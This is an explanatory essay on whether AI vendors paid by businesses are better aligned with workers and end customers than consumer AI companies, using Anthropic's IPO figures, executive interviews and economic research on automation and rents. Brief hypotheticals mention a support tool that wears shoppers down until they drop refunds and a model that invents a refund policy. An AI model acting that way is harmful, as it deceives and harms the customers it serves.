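# Are AI vendors that sell to businesses more aligned with workers and customers than consumer AI companies?

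## Who pays for AI products, who uses them and who is affected

An enterprise vendor earns most of its revenue by selling software or AI services to organisations. A consumer AI company earns most of its AI revenue from individuals, through subscriptions, purchases or the advertising they see. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, best fits the enterprise description. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the usual example of a consumer company. Some executives argue that selling to businesses gives an AI company better reasons to treat people well. Critics reply that those businesses are also employers, whose interests may conflict with their workers' interests.

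When a retailer pays for an AI customer support tool, its support staff work with it all day. The tool drafts replies, looks up orders and hands staff the conversations it cannot finish. If it finishes enough of them on its own, the retailer needs fewer staff, and may lay some off or not replace those who leave. A shopper who contacts support about a missing parcel did not choose the tool and may not realise that it is a machine.

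That makes four groups: the buyer, the worker who uses the product, the worker whom the product may displace, and the end customer. Their interests can easily conflict. Suppose the vendor upgrades the tool so that it can issue refunds by itself. The retailer saves on wages. Shoppers with ordinary refunds get their money in a minute, but those with unusual cases may find it harder to reach a person. The staff who stay do less dull work but spend their day on difficult calls. The staff who used to process refunds may lose their jobs. Whether the upgrade was good for "workers and customers" therefore has at least three different answers, one each for the shoppers, the staff who stay and the staff who are displaced.

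When an AI vendor sells to a retailer, "customer" can mean the retailer or the retailer's shoppers. An executive at the vendor can truthfully say that the company does well only when its customers do well, and mean only the retailer. "Worker" is also hard to treat as a single category, because the same support agent can welcome the tool at first and lose their job because of it months later.

A buyer-user split exists when the person who chooses and pays for a product is not the person who uses it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Few of them can have had any say in the choice. The split also occurs in consumer products, since advertisers pay for some free chatbots. With a paid personal subscription, the buyer and the user are the same person, even when the subscription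 is for work. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work. If a paralegal buys her own subscription to help with her contracts, the payment counts as consumer revenue even though she is using the product for her job.

### Incentives and model behaviour

Incentive alignment is the degree to which a company earns more when a given group is better off. A company has a separate level of alignment with each group, such as buyers or shoppers. One way to assess alignment is to look at how a change to the product would affect the vendor's income. For example, a button that connects shoppers to a human at once helps the shoppers and lets support staff keep more of their work. Adding it reduces the vendor's income if the vendor charges for each conversation the tool finishes alone, but not if it charges a fixed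 fee for each member of staff.

End customers can usually influence an AI vendor only indirectly. A shopper treated badly by a retailer's AI tool has no contract with the vendor to cancel. She can stop buying from the retailer, which may eventually notice, trace the loss to the tool, and complain to the vendor or switch to another. Any of these steps can fail, and failure is more likely where people cannot leave, as with a water company or a benefits office.

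Model alignment is whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. It is separate from the alignment of a vendor's incentives, and either kind can exist without the other. A support tool may perfectly follow instructions to wear shoppers down until they give up on a refund, in which case the model is behaving as instructed but the incentive behind it is bad for shoppers. A vendor that profits from pleasing shoppers may still ship a model that invents a refund policy. Anthropic told investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and selling to businesses does not remove that risk. The two kinds of alignment can affect each other, since what a company earns from influences what it trains its models to do, but evidence about one is not automatically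 evidence about the other.

A legal duty is also different from a financial incentive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which obliges its directors to consider more than profit. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a requirement to balance stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and a stated public purpose. Displaced support staff would seem to qualify as materially affected. But the duty does not make their welfare profitable, and meeting it can cost money. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $2 billion that the company would put at risk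 by fully enforcing its rules.

### Ways of charging

AI companies charge in five main ways, and Anthropic's price list, as Sacra gives it, supplies examples of most of them.

- Seat pricing is a fixed fee for each human user of the software, such as the $20 a month that a company pays for a standard place on Claude's Team plan if it pays by the year.
- Usage pricing is a fee for the amount of computation or the number of actions consumed, often counted in tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and bill use; a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20.
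- Outcome pricing is a fee for each finished result, such as a customer query that the tool resolves.
- A consumer subscription is a regular fee that an individual pays for personal access, from $20 a month for Claude Pro to $200 for the largest Max plan.
- Advertising revenue comes from third parties who pay to put messages in front of the people using a product.

Real contracts mix these pricing methods. An organisation that signs up for Claude Enterprise without going through a salesperson pays from $20 a month per seat, with a minimum of 20 seats, and pays for usage on top. Anthropic also sells a service for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The service costs eight cents per hour of active session, plus tokens, and needs no human user. How far each method rewards a vendor for replacing people depends on arithmetic covered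 later.

### Where the revenue comes from

The best available figures are Anthropic's, because it had to publish them to go public. It filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

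The usual estimate is that about four fifths of Anthropic's business comes from organisations. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* gives 80%, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says "roughly 80%". Both figures date from before the public filing. In the amended filing, Anthropic reported that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions. These figures are no evidence for or against the analysts' estimate, because they divide revenue by how customers are charged. Subscriptions include the seats that companies buy for their staff, and usage fees include what independent developers spend on their own projects, so the business share could be above or below 79%.

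Splitting revenue by customer size helps a little more. Sacra relays that customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and that some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic has more than 11,900 of these large customers, about 250 of them above $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These figures imply that the average large customer brought in about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro. The small customers therefore look much like consumer subscribers, and the large ones like enterprise clients. But the split doesn't fully separate individuals from organisations, because Anthropic's count of large customers includes "prosumers", individuals who buy on a professional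 scale.

The large accounts have grown quickly. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. Ordinary office staff do not seem to be the main cause. Claude Enterprise users who do not write code average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), and at that rate it would take about 2,400 of them to equal one average large account. Programming and software that calls the models automatically probably account for much of the difference.

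Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Emarketer expected 30% of American internet users to use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, against 5.4% for Anthropic's Claude. But OpenAI also sells coding agents, workplace products and access to its models. Without a published split of revenue between consumers and businesses, the label "consumer company" is based on who uses ChatGPT, which is weaker evidence than who pays OpenAI.

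OpenAI's $50 billion is also not directly comparable with the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for Anthropic at the end of October. Both figures are projections from a short period. Anthropic's is calculated by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and adding monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column by Karen Kwok that Willison (2026) quotes. The companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic books the full sale, and Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, points out that this lifts its headline revenue above that of peers who book only their share. Axios reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI came from adjusting OpenAI's revenue to match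 Anthropic's way of counting.

AI revenue is hard to separate at Microsoft, Google and Meta because it is part of much larger businesses. Microsoft sells AI as part of its cloud and office software, Google sells it as part of search, cloud and office software, and Meta uses it mostly to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

| Company | How its AI earns money | Business and consumer shares, late 2026 |
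|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees, business seats, individual subscriptions; no advertising | About 80% business on analysts' estimates from before the public filing; the filing itself splits revenue into 79% usage and 21% subscriptions |
| OpenAI | Individual subscriptions, business seats, usage fees, advertising on ChatGPT's cheaper tiers | About $50 billion a year in total; no split in a public filing |
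| Microsoft | Cloud usage and business seats, with some consumer subscriptions and advertising | No separate split for AI |
| Google | Search advertising, cloud usage, business seats, consumer subscriptions | No separate split for AI |
| Meta | Mainly advertising on Facebook and Instagram | No separate split for AI; advertising dominates the company's revenue |

Meta's advertisers are businesses, so sorting companies only by who pays would make Meta an enterprise vendor, with a larger share of its revenue coming from businesses than Anthropic's. Meta counts as a consumer company in the table because its advertisers are buying individuals' attention.

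No large AI company is purely an enterprise vendor or purely a consumer company. Anthropic, the leading enterprise vendor, has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, but it also sells subscriptions to millions of individuals. Google and Microsoft earn money from both advertising and office software, and they and Amazon resell Claude through their clouds. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to those three companies for computing power at $269 billion or more, so Anthropic's growth brings revenue to some of the world's largest sellers of advertising. It therefore makes more sense to compare kinds of revenue than companies, and to ask which of the four groups each kind rewards a vendor for serving.

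People who have considered the question hold one of three positions. The first is that selling to businesses helps, because a company that organisations pay for useful work earns more by doing it well and has little reason to compete for anyone's attention. The second is that it harms workers, because the customer is an employer, who may pay the vendor to replace or monitor staff. The third is that the business model matters little, and that competition, law, the people in charge and the abilities of the technology have more effect on how workers and customers fare.

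## The case for vendors paid by businesses

Technology executives were making this case before ChatGPT existed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, left in 2008 to start Asana, which sells software for assigning and tracking work. In November 2018, after Facebook had faced the Cambridge Analytica scandal and a data breach affecting 30 million users that year, he praised "a straightforward business model where you create something valuable for companies" and they pay for it, and said such work had "a lot fewer rough edges" (Business Insider India, *Facebook co-founder and Asana CEO Dustin Moskovitz seems to be glad*, 2018).

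Moskovitz said Asana lacked the rough edges because it provides infrastructure and is "not a content platform". That would be true whoever paid for the product. A task list would not spread rumours to millions of strangers even if advertisers funded it. Facebook and Asana differ in what they make and who pays them, so comparing them cannot show how much the payer matters. Moskovitz also had a company to promote. The day after the interview, Asana announced that it had raised $50 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he had stepped down as chief executive but was still Asana's chairman.

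### Attention and useful work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, applied the argument to AI in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. The interview took place on April 30, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. A shorter version of his answer aired on June 10 in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and Bloomberg Originals (2026) posted the extended recording a week later.

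Chang asked whether Anthropic's early bet on coding and business customers was a decision about values or about business. Amodei said that AI models are so expensive to build that the developer has to be a company with a business model, and that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray those values or become irrelevant. He gave the example of social media, where he argued that advertising gives a company reason to "maximize the number of minutes you're paying attention", which encourages engagement (how long and how often people use a product, treated as a target) and even addiction.

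He argued that businesses pay for useful work. His examples were curing diseases with drug companies and academic groups, cheaper energy, education, health in the developing world and economic growth, most of which he counted as "enterprise". He added that business customers care about trust and stay with a vendor for years, which gives the vendor reason to deliver what it promised. He concluded that the business model "largely aligns with our values". He acknowledged that conflicts still arise, but thought there were far fewer than there would otherwise be.

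The list shows that many good uses of AI have organisations as customers, but not that most of what organisations buy is good, since debt collectors are enterprises too. Amodei's category is also very wide, covering charities and university laboratories, whose aims have little in common with those of a retailer trying to cut its support budget. Some customers also count for more than others. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its incentives in selling to enterprises depend a good deal on what those five want.

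His point about trust has better support. Fortune (2026), writing about an essay Amodei published in January, explained that many of Anthropic's steps against catastrophic risks had also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. A bank that lets an agent access its accounts has reason to pay more for one that follows instructions. This gives the vendor an incentive to make its models safer, but also to make them do what the bank wants, which may or may not suit the bank's tellers and borrowers.

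Amodei had made a related claim at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, arguing that whether a developer sells to businesses or consumers affects the model itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just declared a "code red", moving staff onto ChatGPT in response to Google's latest AI. Amodei replied that "we don't have to do any code reds" because Anthropic sells to businesses, Rocket Drew of The Information reported. Analytics India Magazine's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic ‘Doesn’t Do Code Reds’* quotes him saying that both rivals were "primarily focused on the consumer". VCPost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that he described optimising Anthropic's models for coding, science and other demanding intellectual work, and not simply for engagement. TeamDay's summary of the talk, *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty'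 Problem*, quotes him calling it "surprising how different the personality and capabilities of the models are" when a developer builds for businesses.

None of these accounts measures the difference. If he is right, his observation also supports his critics' case, because a developer that fits its models to what businesses want will also fit them to what employers want.

Amodei gains if customers and investors believe him. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* read his DealBook message as mainly about where AI's economic value lies. About six months after he spoke to Chang, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its registration statement gives a company organised by him and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. But he also admitted in February that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed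 to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. He told Chang that cutting off access to Claude in China had cost several hundred million dollars, when that was a significant part of revenue. Withholding Mythos, a model that Anthropic judged too useful to hackers for public release, had also hurt the company commercially. In both cases customers would have paid for the product, but selling it conflicted with the company's values as he describes them.

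### The argument against advertising

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, an essay from February 2026, makes a narrower argument for keeping advertisements out of Claude. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore stress, surroundings or habits, depending on what seemed most likely to help. The developer of an ad-funded assistant also stands to gain if the conversation ends in a sale, perhaps of a mattress, and the user may be unable to tell whether that influenced the advice.

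Anthropic argues that putting the advertisements in a separate box would not solve the problem, because the developer would still have a reason to increase how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic also analyzed Claude conversations and found that an appreciable portion involve sensitive or deeply personal subjects, which makes commercial influence more troubling there than in search results. It expects advertising to spread once a company has built revenue targets around it, but grants that advertisements people choose to see might avoid some of these difficulties.

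Anthropic says its revenue comes from "enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions". A student who pays $20 a month for Claude Pro is as free of advertisers' influence as a bank with a large contract, so the essay's argument against advertising gives no reason to prefer businesses to paying individuals. Individuals even have one advantage, because no employer's interests can affect how the product serves them.

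The remark about short conversations is also awkward for Anthropic because most of its revenue comes from usage fees, and a vendor that charges by the token earns more from longer answers.

The policy sets Claude apart from ChatGPT, which began carrying advertisements the same month, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise it. The policy is also not permanent, as Anthropic promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the stock market listing and the company's heavy financial commitments could make the policy harder to maintain, though Anthropic still rules out advertisements in Claude.

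### Why employers might keep their staff

Aaron Levie argues that business customers will keep their workers, which Amodei's reasons for preferring those customers do not show. Levie is the chief executive of Box, which stores and secures documents for businesses. He made the argument to the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*, in May 2026.

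Levie estimates that people account for perhaps 90% of the activity in business software today, and that agents will account for 90% in about three years. If total activity stayed the same, people would do a ninth of what they do now. If people kept doing as much as they do now, total activity would have to grow to nine times today's level. Levie expects roughly the same number of people, or more, with agents added on top.

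On that forecast, vendors would charge for each employee's seat and, past a certain volume, for what the employee's agents consume. Employees would keep their seats because the software needs a record of which data each person may see. Their agents would work under the same permissions, but far faster than anyone can click. Levie's example is Box's own use of Salesforce, a program for managing sales. Box expects to end the year with more salespeople, and so more Salesforce seats, than it started with, and to find many new uses for agents on the same system.

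He argues that employers would keep their workers because the last part of a job is worth the most. Someone who gets an AI model to draft a contract or build an app sees the first 80% of a lawyer's or engineer's work and mistakes it for the whole. He calls the remaining 20% "all the value creation of that profession". It includes an accountant asking about documents the client forgot, and an engineer keeping the software running for a year and responding to attacks, even at night.

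Levie also expects demand for work to rise as it gets cheaper. Once clients know what AI can do, they ask for more, so the 90% of a job that a machine can handle soon amounts to only half of what they expect. He said this happened to him on a small scale when he spent up to half an hour having an AI tool research companies in a city he was about to visit. He then spent two hours emailing the people it had found, and wondered whether to give somebody the job full-time.

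His larger example is software, where a project that once took 30 or 50 engineers may now take 5 or 10. That puts it within reach of drug makers and manufacturers that could never compete with Google for staff. He predicts that there will be more software engineers in three years than there are now. In an earlier interview, transcribed in Every's *How Box Is Building an AI-first Company* (2025), he discusses this idea as the Jevons paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently may end up using more of it in total.

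Levie has a financial interest in this forecast. Box charges by the seat, so it would lose revenue if its customers cut staff, and he was speaking when investors feared that agents would make much business software unnecessary. That is a reason to be wary of his prediction, but seat pricing also does align Box's incentives with those of its customers' workers on employment. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

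### The premises

Assembled from these speakers, the case has four premises:

1. What a business pays an AI vendor tracks how useful the product is to that business.
2. The buyer can judge how useful the product is.
3. What is useful to the buyer is good for the buyer's workers.
4. Revenue from attention lacks these properties.

A claim about end customers would also depend on what is useful to a retailer being good for its shoppers. Competition between shops makes this somewhat more plausible, but none of the four speakers argues for it.

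Payment tracks usefulness only loosely and after a delay. Levie himself says that staff with access to agents could set them running on large amounts of work, "maybe 70% of which is not valuable", and that an employer can't tell which part is worthless until the agents have done it. By then, a vendor that charges for usage has billed for all of it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand. The sum is hard to believe because it equals about 18% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026, but smaller accidents of the same kind are quite plausible.

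Over time, buyers can correct the error. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some openly available models are as good as the expensive ones, and called the risk of businesses switching "existential". But vendors have reason to fear losing customers only if switching is practical. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic has never relied on customers' reluctance to switch, while TeamDay's account of his DealBook talk lists several obstacles to switching, including the habits that customers build around one model's personality.

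Businesses have advantages over individuals in judging whether an AI product is useful. A company can run a trial on one team and compare the results with another's, which few individuals do before buying a $20 subscription. But the people who sign the contract are often far from the work. *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering* (Angelo, 2026) reports Levie's complaint that technology executives see only AI's "happy path", the demonstration in which everything goes right, while employees also see what goes wrong. Employees aren't neutral judges either. Levie told Newton that people tend to think their own work deserves the tokens most. When executives overrate a tool, the vendor makes a sale, and workers can lose their jobs even though the tool can't do their work.

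The contrast with advertising is real but less sharp than Amodei makes it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a platform without competitors that chooses its answer quality, amount of advertising and subscription prices together. The paper assumes that advertisements make answers less valuable to users, but also that better answers increase advertising revenue. If the second assumption holds, advertising revenue also depends partly on how useful the answers are.

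In their model, advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none from a platform that sold only subscriptions. But advertising also makes the middle plans worse, which leaves people on the best plan with a weaker alternative, so the platform can charge them more for an ad-free service that has not improved. A moderate cap on advertising can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit. These results come from a hypothetical monopoly, not from observing real users, but they show that funding by advertisers need not be worse for everyone.

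Advertising is also a small part of revenue at OpenAI, the main consumer AI company. Ji and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of $1 billion in annualised revenue from ChatGPT advertisements at the end of August 2026. That is roughly 2% of the company's total of about $50 billion in November. The incentive to keep people using ChatGPT for longer may grow as advertising does, but a comparison between business customers and advertisers leaves out the individuals who pay OpenAI for subscriptions.

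Even if the premises about payment, judgement and advertising are true, the claim that business revenue favours workers still depends on the remaining premise, that what is useful to the buyer is good for its workers. A retailer could pay for a support tool that resolves queries well and shows no advertisements, measure the savings correctly, and then dismiss half its support staff without contradicting the other three premises.

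Levie's argument is the main support for this case, and it works better for some occupations than for others. If AI takes over 80% of an accountant's work and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, each accountant can serve five times as many clients, so the firm needs the same number of accountants only if demand grows fivefold. The value of the last 20% explains why the firm will still employ accountants, but not how many. The same arithmetic applies to Levie's engineers. If a project that took 30 people now takes 10, the world must start three times as many projects to employ as many engineers, or ten times as many if a project has gone from 50 people to 5.

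That growth is conceivable for software, since most companies have long lists of programs they could never afford. It is harder to expect in insurance. Levie mentions customers who want to automate their entire claims process, but cheaper processing will not increase the number of car crashes that lead to claims. The early evidence in Platformer is mixed even for technology workers. Technology companies announced nearly 46,000 layoffs in March 2026, yet openings for software engineers were at their highest in three years.

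Levie also admits that the remaining work may be dull. Some engineers already complain that their job consists of reviewing AI output, though he expects doctors and bankers to be glad to lose their paperwork. Amodei, who forecasts heavy losses of entry-level office jobs, doubts that people will keep doing the last 20%. He told Chang that automation of a job eventually gets close to 100%.

Amodei's description of his customers also counts against the premise that what is useful to an employer is reliably good for its staff. He said businesses that talk to Anthropic can either do the same work with fewer people or do more with the people they have, and that "when we can" the company tries to push them towards doing more. If the premise were true, Anthropic would have no need to push. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted his explanation that doing more is harder because it "requires creativity", whereas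 doing the same with less leads to layoffs. Anthropic can sell Claude to employers who choose either course.

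## The case that business customers pull vendors towards replacing workers

The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the employers who buy AI and the companies that develop it both have reasons to favour tools that replace workers. They offer this as an explanation of why an employer might do the same work with fewer people even when another choice would produce more. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, so the essay attracted attention, some of it hostile.

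They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". This is harder than it sounds, because expertise earns a high wage only if it is both needed and scarce. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training.

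The economists' main example is aircraft maintenance. The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians, with median pay of $79,000, and certification requires specific training and federal exams. The economists imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for these workers.

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane.
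- The AMT Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs and readings from the plane. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and helps with rare faults.
- AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with very few experienced mechanics.

All three would help keep aircraft or spacecraft running. But with the Automator, the airline would no longer need the mechanics' training and would have no reason to keep paying for it. Mechanics' pay would fall even if the airline hired more of them.

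### Five kinds of technological change

The Automator is an automation technology, meaning it gives machines tasks that people used to do. Automation usually makes production cheaper, and some workers gain from it, such as pilots who spend less time waiting for repairs. But it lowers the value of the expertise it replaces and reduces workers' share of the industry's income.

The Assistant is partly an expertise-levelling technology, which lets less expert workers do tasks that once required more expertise. A new mechanic who uses it can take on repairs that used to go to a veteran. The new mechanic's pay may rise, but the veteran faces more competition and benefits only by moving on to harder work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call the effect on workers ambiguous.

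Labour-augmenting technologies make workers faster at what they already do, as when a mechanic swaps a hand wrench for a powered one. Capital-augmenting technologies improve a machine already in use, such as the powered wrench. Neither changes which tasks people do, and the effect on pay depends on prices. Suppose mechanics can do twice as many inspections an hour. If the price of an inspection falls by 40%, an hour's work brings in 20% more than before, but if the price falls by 60%, it brings in 20% less.

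Liftoff is one of the technologies that create new tasks, the only kind the economists consider unambiguously pro-worker. These technologies increase demand for human work and make new expertise valuable without reducing the value of anyone else's. Data science is a real example. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940.

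New jobs are not always good jobs, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and these paid little because most people could learn them quickly. New tasks also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, American automation mainly hit factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree.

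The same AI model could power either the Automator or the Assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using the technology, so which product vendors build depends largely on what employers want to buy.

### Why an employer might automate too much

Under ideal competition, an employer would buy whichever tool raised productivity most, and the Assistant would sell well if it worked. Acemoglu and colleagues think employers are buying too few tools like it. One possible reason they give is that developers assume customers care only about cutting costs, and so offer few tools that do anything else. Competition should correct that mistake in time. Their other explanations concern employers' power over pay, which competition between developers would not obviously change.

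An airline in a dispute with its mechanics' union might prefer the Automator because it makes the mechanics easier to replace. The Assistant would make them more important to the airline and strengthen their position in the next pay negotiation. Automation can raise profits in this way without raising output at all. (Cheaper monitoring can also hold down pay, because an employer that can enforce effort has less need to reward it.)

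Employers may also want to avoid paying rents, which in economics means pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Workers may get a rent because of a union contract or a licensing rule, or because their employer pays extra to keep them motivated. Removing a rent saves the employer money, like cutting any other cost, but it frees no resources for the economy as a whole because the rent is a transfer from the employer to the worker.

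Suppose that a retailer pays a support agent $54,000 a year, and that the agent could earn $40,000 elsewhere, doing work worth $40,000. An AI tool can handle the same queries equally well for $47,000, all of which goes on computing and engineering. The retailer saves $7,000 by replacing the agent, who takes the other job and loses $14,000. The economy gains $40,000 worth of work in the agent's new job but uses up $47,000 of resources to run the tool, so it is $7,000 worse off. Whether the replacement wastes resources depends on how much the tool costs:

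| Yearly cost of the tool | Retailer | Agent | Economy as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | Does not buy it | No change | No change |
| $47,000 | Gains $7,000 | Loses $14,000 | Loses $7,000 |
| $30,000 | Gains $24,000 | Loses $14,000 | Gains $10,000 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, derive the general rule. For each unit of output, a firm automates a task inefficiently when

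wage cost in this job > cost of the machine > wage cost at what similar workers earn on average.

In the example, that means any tool that costs between $40,000 and $54,000. As AI gets cheaper, more tools will cost less than $40,000, and replacing the agent will then make the economy richer, though the agent will still lose $14,000. Falling prices therefore weaken the argument that employers waste resources by automating, but not the argument that employers' interests differ from their workers'.

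Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines sell for what they cost to make, but a vendor with few competitors could charge more. Suppose a tool costs $30,000 to run and replaces an agent who earns $54,000. If the vendor charges $47,000, the retailer still gains $7,000 and the vendor makes $17,000. The retailer would pay just under $54,000 at most to replace this agent, but just under $40,000 at most to replace an equally productive agent who earns $40,000. The vendor can therefore earn more by replacing staff who receive rents, so it has a direct interest in automating the jobs that workers would least like to lose.

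### The evidence on rents

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They estimated how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over, using the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery across 49 industries.

If automation only reduced demand for a group's work, wages should fall by a similar proportion throughout the group. If it also removed jobs that paid rents, better-paid members should lose more, except perhaps at the very top, where some jobs still can't be automated. The data fit the second pattern. For every ten percentage points of its tasks that a group lost, wages fell relative to less exposed groups by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25–30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles.

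In a different test, Acemoglu and Restrepo tracked which jobs people had moved out of. They looked for signs that a job paid rents, such as higher wages than similar workers earned elsewhere, large pay cuts for people who lost it, and few people quitting. Low quit rates help distinguish these jobs from ones that pay well only to make up for being unpleasant or dangerous, which people have less reason to keep. Groups that lost more tasks to automation had moved further away from the jobs that paid rents.

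The two tests gave similar results. On average, automation removed workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere, the premium used in the example above. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings raised American productivity by 3% over the period, but that the loss of these jobs offset 60–90% of the gain.

This is good evidence that automation hit jobs with rents, but weaker evidence about what managers intended. A manager who only compares the price of a machine with a wage will replace the best-paid staff first, without any plan to weaken them. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News article, quotes Acemoglu's view that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits rose. That is plausible, but the study includes no observations of managers making that choice.

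The results also may not apply well to AI, because the data stop before generative AI and the method assumes that only routine tasks were automated. The productivity estimate also assumes that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, a figure that comes from industrial robots. If the true savings were larger, rents would have offset a smaller share of the gain.

Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count high pay for rare skills as a rent, either. A lawyer may earn a lot because few people can do her work, and a firm that replaces her with a cheaper machine may be saving real resources. Much of the work that AI threatens requires rare skills, so AI could severely harm those workers without being inefficient. The paper discloses that Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

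### Why vendors might follow their customers

If employers prefer automation, developers earn more by supplying it. Acemoglu and colleagues add that developers can keep favouring automation even after the original demand fades. In their account, the leading AI firms have become good at building automation software and selling it to enterprises. Their staff and products suit that market, so another automation tool is easier to sell than something like the Assistant, which might take years to develop and compete with the firm's existing products. Start-ups that build on those firms' models, or hope to sell to them, have reason to make the same choice. Economists call this path dependence, because past choices make some later ones cheaper than others.

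This argument comes closest in the essay to criticizing enterprise vendors as such, and it has the least evidence behind it. Acemoglu and colleagues give no figures for how much developers spend on each kind of tool. They say that "no authoritative estimates exist", cite "anecdotal evidence" and call their view of what firms are adopting an "informal assessment". They also acknowledge that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible, though they doubt this is the whole explanation. If it were the whole explanation, employers could be rejecting the tools for ordinary commercial reasons.

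Another of their explanations, which has little to do with who pays, is that AI researchers are attached to the goal of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That goal is at least as close to replacing workers as anything in Anthropic's sales pitch, even though OpenAI is more consumer-focused than Anthropic.

In the essay, Acemoglu and colleagues object to dominant firms that profit from automation and to those that profit from digital advertising, and argue that both discourage pro-worker tools. Their argument counts against the premise that what is useful to an employer is good for its staff, but it gives no reason to think that a consumer company funded by advertising would treat those staff any better.

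Selling to organisations can also pull a vendor towards helping workers. The economists want governments to use their spending on health care and education to encourage tools that help nurses and teachers. American government insurance programmes pay about 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. A vendor that wanted those contracts would have reason to build what the buyers asked for. Organisations chose two of the essay's examples of promising tools, one for electricians at Schneider Electric and one for examiners at the US patent office.

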